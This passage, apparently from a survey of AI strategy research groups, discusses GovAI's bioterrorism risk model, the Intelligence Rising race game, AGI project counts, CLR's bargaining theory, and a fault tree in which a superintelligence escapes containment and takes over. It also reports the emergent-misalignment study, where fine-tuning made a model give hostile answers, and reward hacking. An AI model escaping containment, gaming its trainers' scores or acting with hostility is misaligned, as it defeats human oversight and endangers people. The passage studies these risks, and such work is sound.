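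| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of these who would also succeed outside one | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
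| Attacks per year (product of the rows above) | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.001 → 0.010 |

Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his totals make sense only if it is the share who succeed. His summary also gives one figure as 33%, while his detailed tables give it as 26%.

The last row adds up to about 0.008 attacks a year without the AI (one every 120 years) and 0.057 with it (one every 18 years). Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The annual chance of such an epidemic therefore rises from about 0.16% without the AI to 1.1% with it. He treats every input as uncertain and runs 100,000 simulations with different values, which give medians of 0.15% without the AI and 1.0% with it.

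An epidemic of this kind would kill about 2.5 million people on his central estimate. Most years would have no such epidemic, but averaged over time, the simulations give a median of 2,000 deaths a year without the AI and 14,000 with it. The 12,000 additional expected deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion, using US disaster officials' value for a life. If AI could also help discover new epidemic viruses, the total would be about 52,000 deaths a year.

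Only about a third of the increased chance of an epidemic comes from the 10-point rise. Righetti also assumes that the AI would double biologists' success rate in the laboratory and multiply other people's by ten. He expects people without a biology doctorate to be twice as likely to try, because they would be more likely to succeed. If only the graduates' success rate changes, the same multiplication gives an annual chance of 0.47% instead of 1.1%. A laboratory trial could measure the graduates' improvement, but researchers would still have to judge how the AI affects people's willingness to attack.

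The AI's help with planning, however, does not change the result. Righetti assumes that the new entrants would be less able than people who could get that far unaided, and that this cancels the benefit of the help, so he leaves the success rate outside the laboratory unchanged.

The model was reviewed by six experts in biosecurity and other subjects and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), who also gave their own estimates. The ranges below are 90% intervals for the scenario with AI.

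| Median estimate | Annual chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 → 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 → 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 → 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti considers the medians similar to his own, and they are close compared with the width of the ranges. But they differ more on the number of deaths that the AI adds, which matters most to a company deciding on safeguards. They imply about 12,000 extra deaths for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the experts. GovAI's web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

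The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before answering, which may have pulled their answers towards his. He also drew on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen his numbers. GovAI reports that AI models had already reached abilities in this field that the experts did not expect until after 2030.

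The number of people who would attempt an attack is the hardest input to estimate. Public records show about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Governments may know more and could improve this estimate. The mean death toll would also be higher than the median of 14,000, because the possible tolls extend much further above that figure than below it.

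The range is too wide to determine exactly how much a company should spend on safeguards. The model is still useful because anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how much it affects the result. Righetti concludes that the risk would justify targeted measures, such as filters on dangerous requests and restricted access to some abilities, and compares them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

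### From long-range strategy to company rules and US policy

Righetti's work is still about catastrophe, but he asks a much narrower question than Dafoe did in 2018, and many of his colleagues now work on subjects less related to catastrophe. GovAI gave computing power and international governance their own headings in its account of its research in 2024 but not in 2025, although some work on both continued. US policy became a separate area, and work on the economics of AI grew.

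American technology companies have become interested in building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amelia Michael of GovAI compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre there with one in the United States and found the totals similar, with cheaper energy in the United States. She warns that public data are sparse, but if she is right, the companies must have other reasons, such as subsidies or fear of delays at home. Other researchers ran a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most tasks. Another team estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks done by a US company's workforce, or 47% if companies partly built the models into their software.

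Research like this is written for a specific reader, who often has to decide by a set date, and it is easier to check. It may be decades before anyone can test an answer to Dafoe's question of which agreements could end a race between great powers, whereas an estimate of what a large data centre in the Emirates would cost can be checked when someone builds one. Some of the older concerns have survived in a more practical form. For example, GovAI's researchers have studied companies that may relax their safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model, which is the kind of race that FHI modelled mathematically in 2013.

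The drawback is that practical research tends to accept the goals of the people it is meant to help. Garfinkel now asks how decision-makers can get valuable AI "developed quickly and adopted widely", as well as how they can protect the public. GovAI's work on building American AI infrastructure and promoting exports serves the first aim. Someone who thinks competition makes AI more dangerous could see this work as harmful, and strategy research is supposed to settle whether it is. One defence is that governments will make these decisions anyway and should have good information when they do. This is reasonable for questions about jobs, but less convincing for questions about how to build faster.

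Garfinkel explains the change by saying that the world has caught up with GovAI's concerns. When GovAI began, the most impressive AI systems played board games and Atari, and the idea that AI would transform society was speculative. Officials and companies now have urgent questions, and it would be strange for GovAI to ignore them. But by focusing on these questions, it has probably given up some of its capacity to ask whether they are the right ones.

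Its plans for 2026 would restore part of this. GovAI wants to study how states use AI, including for military purposes, and what happens when AI automates AI research. Both subjects are close to Dafoe's original agenda. It also plans to publish threat models of AI-assisted cybercrime, chemical attacks and attacks on electrical grids, and to help companies comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union. John Halstead has taken over the threat modelling team from Righetti, who is moving to more hands-on biosecurity work.

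The research team is due to grow by 25–50% during 2026, to between 21 and 26 people, after six new staff joined GovAI in January. GovAI is setting up an office in Washington to expand its presence there. It also wants to offer more training for careers outside research and policy, and has added a fellowship track for people with experience in fields such as communications, fundraising and operations. It expects about 100 fellows across its British and American programmes, and plans to run a part-time policy course for congressional and executive staff from September to November.

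## CSER and GCRI: AI studied among other catastrophic risks

Unlike GovAI, which works only on AI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) also study nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other threats. One argument for this breadth is that reducing one risk can increase another, which someone who studies only one risk could easily miss. For example, if a government kept nuclear explosives ready to deflect an asteroid, they might make a war more likely.

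### A centre inside Cambridge University

The philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. Tallinn also became a major donor to the field. CSER's sister centre at Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, specialises in AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly of FHI, went on to lead its AI: Futures and Responsibility programme. The two centres share some staff. Shahar Avin, who works on AI strategy, had posts at both in 2024.

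CSER depends on outside grants even for its most senior post. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, gave it $1 million, which helped fund a director for five years. The funder says in its grant summary, *University of Cambridge*, that CSER could not have recruited Matthew Connelly, who started in July 2023, without this support. By May 2026 CSER had a new director, S. M. Amadae, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page. The page listed 53 people, including support staff, across the whole institute, of which CSER is one part.

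Public money pays for some of CSER's current work. In April 2026 the university advertised a fixed-term job there, *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), with a salary between £31,236 and £46,049. UKRI, the British government's research funder, pays for EvEx (Evidence Exchange), a programme to give public servants better access to research. A university centre can join a national programme like this much more easily than a small charity can. But the person hired will spend their time on a programme that isn't specifically about AI or catastrophe.

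### Intelligence Rising

Avin also co-created Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. He first tried the idea in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of FHI, as a role-play with no fixed rules. After two years of experiments, a larger group turned it into a structured game at an FHI workshop in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and what three of the game's organisers learned from 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024.

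Players form four teams. Two usually represent the United States and China, and the other two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and separate scores for soft, hard and cyber power. In each turn the teams negotiate, then choose their moves without knowing what the others will do. A team may take two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, and it divides its research effort among possible AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator works out the results of all the moves together, using the teams' scores and a good deal of personal judgement.

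Teams do research to advance through a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by acting in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, players can build radically transformative AI, with effects comparable to those of farming or the steam engine. This AI may be a single system that pursues goals or a collection of separate services, the alternative that Eric Drexler proposed at FHI. Along the way, new applications cause problems that players can try to reduce.

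A team can meet its own victory conditions, but in some outcomes everyone loses. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe. Several teams often deploy in the same final turn, and each rolls separately. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly. If, for illustration, each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the risk of a bad ending would be 20% with one system and about 49% (1 − 0.8³) with three. FHI's mathematical model of an AI race left out this added risk because it allowed only one winner.

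Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies almost always began to race when all research was public. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own work. Theft of models and research secrets was one of the most common events in the game, and teams often broke agreements in secret. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty to hold back advanced research until the safety work is complete, but continues the research. Companies tended to side with their home governments, and the losing side in a race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Disruptions to chip supplies, usually due to conflict over Taiwan, slowed AI development but did not stop it.

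Negotiations in the last turns usually failed. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over many game years and agreed on ways to check compliance. Even then, the ending usually depended on a dice roll. Governments that took strong action on safety early in the game sometimes lost interest later, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think real governments could do the same.

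Running the game also made the organisers more worried that fear of a rival's AI could start a war, and more willing to accept a future in which China "wins" the race, provided that an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They now think that states with opposing ideologies will often need such guarantees from each other for things to go well.

These lessons are weaker evidence than you might expect from the number of sessions. The organisers designed the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early, so it is no surprise that governments often fell behind. The same three people helped create the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' moves and wrote about the results. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, and for the others they relied mostly on memory and reports they had written for some clients. They also compared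 notes over the years, so their accounts are not independent.

The players were also unusual, since five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their background makes the moves more realistic, and it is worrying that people who knew the arguments against racing raced anyway. But players in a game with victory conditions may take risks they would avoid with real lives at stake. The game is mainly a teaching exercise, and its organisers do not claim it can predict how likely a war or disaster is. Its advantage over a formula is that players can lie, steal, form alliances and invent moves that a modeller would not have included.

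### Counting the projects that aim at general intelligence

GCRI is much smaller than CSER. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who had met at a Society for Risk Analysis conference, founded it in 2011 and applied the methods of risk analysis to catastrophic risks. GCRI thought that research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, no longer reflected what developers were doing. Baum therefore spent several months trying to list every project in the world that aimed to build AGI.

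Baum compiled GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) from web searches, earlier technical surveys, and the field's journal and conference papers. He recorded each project's location, type of institution, size and goals, and whether it published its code, had military connections or worked on safety. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020), and also searched the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing website GitHub. They found many projects that the first survey had missed, so they corrected the figures for 2017.

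| | 2017, first count | 2017, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Projects in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Projects in academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Projects with openly available code | 25 | 32 | 33 |

The field grew by only two projects in three years. The second original total was 60% higher than the first, but almost all of that increase came from better searching. The main change was a move from universities to companies. The number of countries includes every country that took part in a project, but the 72 projects active in 2020 had their headquarters in only 23 countries, and 32 of the projects were based in the United States.

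Most projects were not active on safety in either survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active only if it had a dedicated effort to address the safety of AGI. The others acknowledged the problem without working on it, dismissed it, or had published nothing about it. A company that worked on safety in private would therefore be counted as inactive. Corporate projects that said they wanted to benefit humanity were often active on safety, while academic projects that aimed to advance knowledge usually weren't.

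The surveys left out projects that used only deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues explained that there were too many to examine one by one and that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to general intelligence. Both reasons made sense in 2020, but the most capable systems have since come from deep learning, and many of the approaches on the 2020 list now seem to have fallen behind. The list predates Anthropic, and its four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two efforts in Lausanne to model the brain.

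A simple count of projects is less useful now that a few companies have most of the control over the most advanced AI, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute to the cost of computing power. Fitzgerald and colleagues partly anticipated this by suggesting that policymakers concentrate on the largest projects. They also considered the relationship between the United States and China more cooperative than competitive, because Americans were involved in six of the nine projects with a Chinese connection. American restrictions on chip exports have since made that hard to believe.

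### A fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. They put the accident at the top, the events that could cause it below, and the causes of those events below that. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough. If the causes are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities. At an OR gate with two causes of probability p and q, it is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

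*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies this method to a single scenario. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. It becomes superintelligent (much more intelligent than humans in every respect), gains enough power to take over the world and then causes a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research. All the numbers below are invented, and each applies only if the conditions above it hold.

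| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| An AI could become superintelligent by improving itself | 80% |
| Somebody builds a seed AI | 50% |
| Containment fails | 40% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 30% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 90% |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals | 90% |

The risk of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 3.9%.

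Two of these numbers come from a lower layer of the tree. Containment fails if the AI's growth gets past any limits (say 80%) and the resulting superintelligence then escapes or was never confined (say 50%), which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Barrett and Baum join these two conditions with "or" in one sentence, but their explanation of the scenario requires both. An OR gate would give 90%.

The 30% probability of unsafe goals depends on two kinds of measures. Those that developers build into the seed AI have a 50% chance of failing, and those they take while it is improving itself have a 60% chance. If either kind is enough by itself, the goals are unsafe only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If both are needed, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 3.9% to 10.4%. Barrett and Baum did not know which was right, so they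 labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. If the two are equally likely, the risk is about 7.1%.

The choice of gate also affects how much safety research can reduce the risk. Suppose research before launch halves the failure rate of the built-in measures, from 50% to 25%. If either kind of measure is enough, the total risk also halves, to 1.9%. If both are necessary, it falls only from 10.4% to 9.1%, because the later measures are still likely to fail. A funder could learn this from the tree even without believing the invented numbers.

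Multiplying the probabilities is also misleading if the conditions have a common cause. For example, a careless developer may neglect both containment and safe goals. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 10% chance of failing at containment and a 5% chance of failing at safe goals, while the other half are careless, with chances of 70% and 55%. The averages still match the table's 40% and 30%, but both failures now occur together in 19.5% of cases instead of 12%, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 3.9% to 6.3%.

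Barrett and Baum also add possible interventions to the tree, such as review boards that could stop dangerous projects and restrictions on what an AI can reach, which could help to contain it. They distinguish three approaches to safe goals, five ways each approach can fail, and failures before or during the AI's self-improvement. This gives 30 points at which safety research could help. Several boxes are labelled "other", which allows the tree to include unknown dangers but gives no information about how likely they are or what would prevent them.

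*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly complains that research on catastrophic AI risk in general is hard to use for setting priorities or deciding how much risk to accept. Luca Righetti could at least estimate each step in his model of bioterrorism, partly because researchers can test how many people succeed in a laboratory, whereas nobody can run a trial of a superintelligence escaping its containment.

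Baum has since turned to existing AI systems. In a 2024 paper, he listed seven characteristics for judging whether a language model could take over the world, and found that the models of the time fell short on all of them. Baum (2026) still considers an imminent takeover unlikely, but describes some of the uncertainty as worrying. The 2024 assessment needs regular updating because it covered particular models and newer ones are much more capable.

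### What small groups gain and lose by covering many risks

GCRI had five core staff at its peak in 2021–22. In late 2024 Barrett took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security and became a senior adviser to GCRI, leaving Baum as its only core team member. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum writes that he considered closing the organisation and takes full responsibility for its small size. He also says that GCRI worked in an environment where people were more interested in single risks than in the connections between them.

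Its output is still large for its size. In 2024 it published five pieces of research, including a survey of 168 scientists about the origin of COVID-19. It also advised 23 people who wanted to work on catastrophic risk and had three fellows. In the first eight months of 2026 it produced at least a dozen publications, including a collection of articles on world peace and a report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk, which Baum wrote with four outside colleagues. Most of the others were commentaries, and only two were mainly about AI.

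Working with outsiders lets GCRI cover subjects in which Baum has no special training, but it doesn't give AI the steady attention it now requires. One person who also writes about Ukraine, Iran, climate change and the ethics of outer space cannot follow new models, laws and company policies in as much detail as GovAI's research team. GCRI's project survey would be especially hard for one person to keep up to date, since the 2020 edition had three authors and four research assistants.

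CSER is less vulnerable to the loss of any one person. It has replaced its director without closing, and its researchers can work with specialists elsewhere in Cambridge. It has also had room for people who disagree with the field's usual assumptions, such as Luke Kemp, who with Carla Cremer co-wrote a critique of existential risk studies. But its researchers depend on grants and fixed-term contracts, and a large grant for another subject can draw the centre away from AI. Such a shift is easier to justify because almost any serious danger fits the centre's purpose.

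GCRI can change direction faster because it has so few people to persuade. In 2025 Baum began to study American democracy, which he thought was under threat, and this led him to question his own profession. He now believes that experts who give politically neutral advice directly to officials leave out ordinary citizens, so no organised public is ready to resist when officials make bad decisions. He wants researchers to help citizens organise, and cites the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control as an example of what this can achieve.

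This challenges most groups that work on AI strategy. The briefing behind the Nunn–Lugar programme was the kind of private expert advice that Baum now considers insufficient, yet it worked. Baum also admits that public campaigns can do harm, as he thinks the movement against nuclear power has done. His own contribution so far is also expert work, consisting mainly of articles about how citizens organise.

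## The Center on Long-Term Risk: preventing conflict and extreme suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on a narrower problem than CSER or GCRI. It tries to reduce s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, mainly by studying how powerful AI systems might come to threaten or fight one another. Volunteers founded it in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. It had no expenses that year and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page.

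The institute developed within the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. In 2020 the foundation renamed the institute the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and stopped using the foundation's own name, except for its legal entities. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and the Swiss foundation stopped operating in 2025.

### How s-risks differ from extinction

Extinction would prevent both future happiness and future suffering, so anyone worried about s-risks has to ask what kind of future would follow if humanity survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 1, an empty one 0 and one of extreme suffering −10. If one in ten of the futures saved from extinction contains such suffering and the rest are good, the average saved future is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, which is worse than an empty one. If only one in a hundred does, the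 average is 0.89.

Clifton (2020) points out in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that the losses from failed bargaining may grow with the abilities of those involved, which is why AI matters here. One danger is extortion. If an AI system cares about people's welfare, a rival can demand concessions by threatening to make people suffer, and may carry out the threat if the system refuses. Giving AI humane values does not remove this danger, because the rival exploits those values.

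Concern about conflict also changes which outcomes look safe. Dafoe counted a totalitarian state that nobody could remove among the main dangers of AI. Jesse Clifton, who led CLR until January 2025, doubts that a single dominant actor would clearly be safer than several competing ones. He writes that such an actor would have nobody left to fight, but that scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest, and that an attempt to concentrate power could start an arms race.

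### Why rational agents might fight

Clifton starts from a question that the political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995, which is why rational states go to war when both would save money and lives by settling. Suppose two states want a territory worth 10 to each, a war would do each of them damage worth 1, and both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning. War is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the first state and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the second. If they divide the territory 6 to 4 instead, each gets 1 more than it would expect from war.

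Private information can prevent such a deal. If the first state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the second thinks it has a 60% chance, the first expects war to be worth 7 and the second expects it to be worth 5, so no division of 10 satisfies both. They could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its own strength.

A settlement can also fail because nobody can enforce it. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Foundation's online version of the agenda, Clifton gives the example of a state that expects its rival to grow stronger. The rival may promise to respect today's border, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise once it is strong enough to break it, so the weakening state may prefer to fight now.

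Fearon's third explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. Clifton considers this less plausible, because the two states could run a trusted simulation of the war and give the winner the whole territory. On average they would get 6 and 4, without the losses of fighting. But the loser of the simulation gets nothing, and could still expect 5 or 3 from a real war. The simulation therefore works only if both states trust it and have bound themselves to accept the result, which requires them to have already dealt with the other two problems.

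AI systems might be better at this than states. They may be able to inspect each other's code, which could reveal private information and show whether a promise is binding. The same abilities could also produce a "commitment race". In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both drivers do this, they crash. Clifton takes the idea from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former lead researcher at CLR who now mostly forecasts AI progress. In a more recent CLR example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done.

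Openness can help, because a country that watches its rival closely may detect a doomsday device before it is finished. It can also hurt, because a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

### A safe Pareto improvement

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld, who worked at CLR from 2016 to 2018, looked for changes that would be Pareto improvements however the parties would otherwise have bargained. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission, much as people might leave a negotiation to an AI system. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff.

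| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, refrain | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better than not having one, whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. Each then wants to demand the desert if the other gives way. If both demand it, they fight a war and get −3 each, and nothing in the game determines who should give way.

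Now the parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army. They also have the commissions treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as war, perhaps by paying them according to the third column below.

| Choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Commissions' scores without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
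| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions see the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. The only change is that when the countries would have gone to war, each now gets 1 instead of −3. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4. Under the old instructions, war would break out one time in 16, so the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to see that neither country can end up worse off.

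The false score for a clash is essential. If the commissions used the real payoff of 1, demanding would always be better than refraining, so both would always demand. A country that would otherwise have won the desert, for a payoff of 2, would then get only 1.

If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army and get 5 while Aliceland got −5. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to follow the new rules only if the other parliament has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country that cheats can then get at most 0.

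This works only if the instructions are public and binding, and the commissions don't make further commitments or delegate the decision again. In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer add the condition that the commissions have no conflicting interests of their own. The commissions must also ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and play two games with the same structure in the same way.

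The assumption about structure is the easiest to doubt. People often choose an option because of its name or context, which a payoff table leaves out. A commission might demand land more readily if it knows that no soldiers will die, even if its pay is the same as it would be for a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any relevant context as information separate from the game. Their assumption would then cover such a case only if the context could somehow be carried over to the second game, so it would apply to fewer real situations.

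The method also needs a harmless substitute for the conflict, which plain Chicken does not provide. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) provide one by letting the drivers sell a contract to an outsider. In their example, each driver loses 9 in a crash, and every other outcome is worth a combined 6 to them. The drivers first play a symbolic version of the game. If their symbolic moves lead to a crash, they choose a good outcome in reality but pay the outsider 24, the difference in combined value, so they have as much reason to avoid a symbolic crash as a real one. An outsider who expects one such crash in 36 games should pay about 0.67 for the contract, and the drivers share the money.

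Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of options per player from three to nine. Safe improvements were much more common, and larger, when the players could pay each other. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. A method meant to avoid one bargaining problem can therefore create another, although the players now disagree only about how to share a gain.

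### From theory to AI systems

A "surrogate goal" applies the same idea to threats. A developer could give an AI an extra, harmless goal, such as preserving a worthless object, and make it care about that goal slightly more than about whatever a blackmailer might otherwise threaten. The blackmailer would then threaten the object, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

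However, making conflict less harmful may encourage agents to demand more, as insurance can encourage carelessness. In April 2026 Anthony DiGiovanni set out CLR's plans for dealing with such problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. One possible condition is that an agent must make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. The other side would have to check how the agent would have behaved in a situation that never happened, which might be possible with readable code but seems very hard with today's AI models.

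CLR's newer experiments use language models, and in its *2025 Plans* it puts most of its research effort into them. It does so partly to build a reputation among AI companies and safety researchers, because it expects many useful measures to be carried out through them. Its staff helped with the original 2025 study of "emergent misalignment", led by Jan Betley. The team gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

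The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples requested insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned from the intention behind the code as well as the code itself. The 20% figure comes from hand-picked questions, so it does not show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

CLR then led work on a possible remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove it once training ends, which makes the model less likely to adopt the behaviour as part of its character. CLR reports that Anthropic found the method effective against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, and against the wider misbehaviour that can follow.

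CLR studies malicious characters because a system with the wrong goal, such as making more paperclips, has no reason to cause suffering for its own sake, but a malicious one might. In unpublished work, it has also tested whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. These experiments are easier to check than the theory of AI conflict, but a chatbot's hostile answers are weak evidence about how a far more powerful system would bargain.

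The experiments proposed in the April 2026 agenda are more closely tied to CLR's theoretical work. CLR wants to test whether models recommend hasty, irreversible commitments, or fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

### Objections

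Critics can object that astronomical suffering is too unlikely, or too far beyond anyone's influence, to deserve a research programme. To the first point, Clifton replies that the possible consequences justify work now, despite great uncertainty about when and how transformative AI will arrive. Because this argument relies on the size of the stakes, it could also justify work on many other remote dangers. On influence, CLR accepts that well-meant measures can backfire and has developed ways to judge when it is safe to act. Much of that work is not public, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it answers the objection.

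CLR thinks advanced AI systems will probably discover safe Pareto improvements without help, but fears that people or early AI systems could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt surrogate goals when it cannot reach a human. A cautious company may well refuse, since a badly designed AI could misuse the exception.

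A more basic disagreement is about ethics. In the invented example above, preventing extinction is harmful on average if extreme suffering counts for −10, but worth 0.4 if it counts for −5. People who think happiness can more easily outweigh suffering will often put preventing extinction first. Center on Long-Term Risk's *2023 fundraiser* (2023) argues to such readers that CLR's research on decision theory, AI timelines and malevolent people is useful to longtermists in general. Almost anyone would also want to avoid a war between AI systems, so the work on conflict is worthwhile under many moral views. That doesn't show that this work should come before other work on AI.

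### Staff, donors and the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had a difficult year after Clifton left as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director, but Taylor left in August. Clifton and Taylor are now trustees. In 2026, CLR's *Team* page listed nine staff (including Cook), four research affiliates and six trustees. DiGiovanni leads the work on safe Pareto improvements. CLR also had eight summer fellows in 2026, twice as many as the year before.

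CLR says its donors include individuals and four institutions: Coefficient Giving, Community Foundation Ireland, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded CLR, later co-founded Macroscopic Ventures and still advises CLR. Macroscopic's support is therefore weaker evidence of outside confidence in CLR than an unconnected donor's would be. A funding shortfall forced CLR to cut its budget sharply in 2023, and in late 2025 it asked for $400,000 to hire more staff and keep a year's reserves.

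The Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for CLR's experiments on spite. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which inspired the foundation's work, argues that AI research could help both people and machines cooperate, a more hopeful starting point than CLR's. The two organisations also share people. Lewis Hammond, the former FHI researcher, was a CLR summer fellow in 2021 and became lead author of the foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Clifton, Oesterheld and Conitzer were among his co-authors. The foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute as its first chief executive, to start in October 2026 (Cooperative AI Foundation, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026).

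## Rethink Priorities and IAPS: from comparing priorities to AI policy

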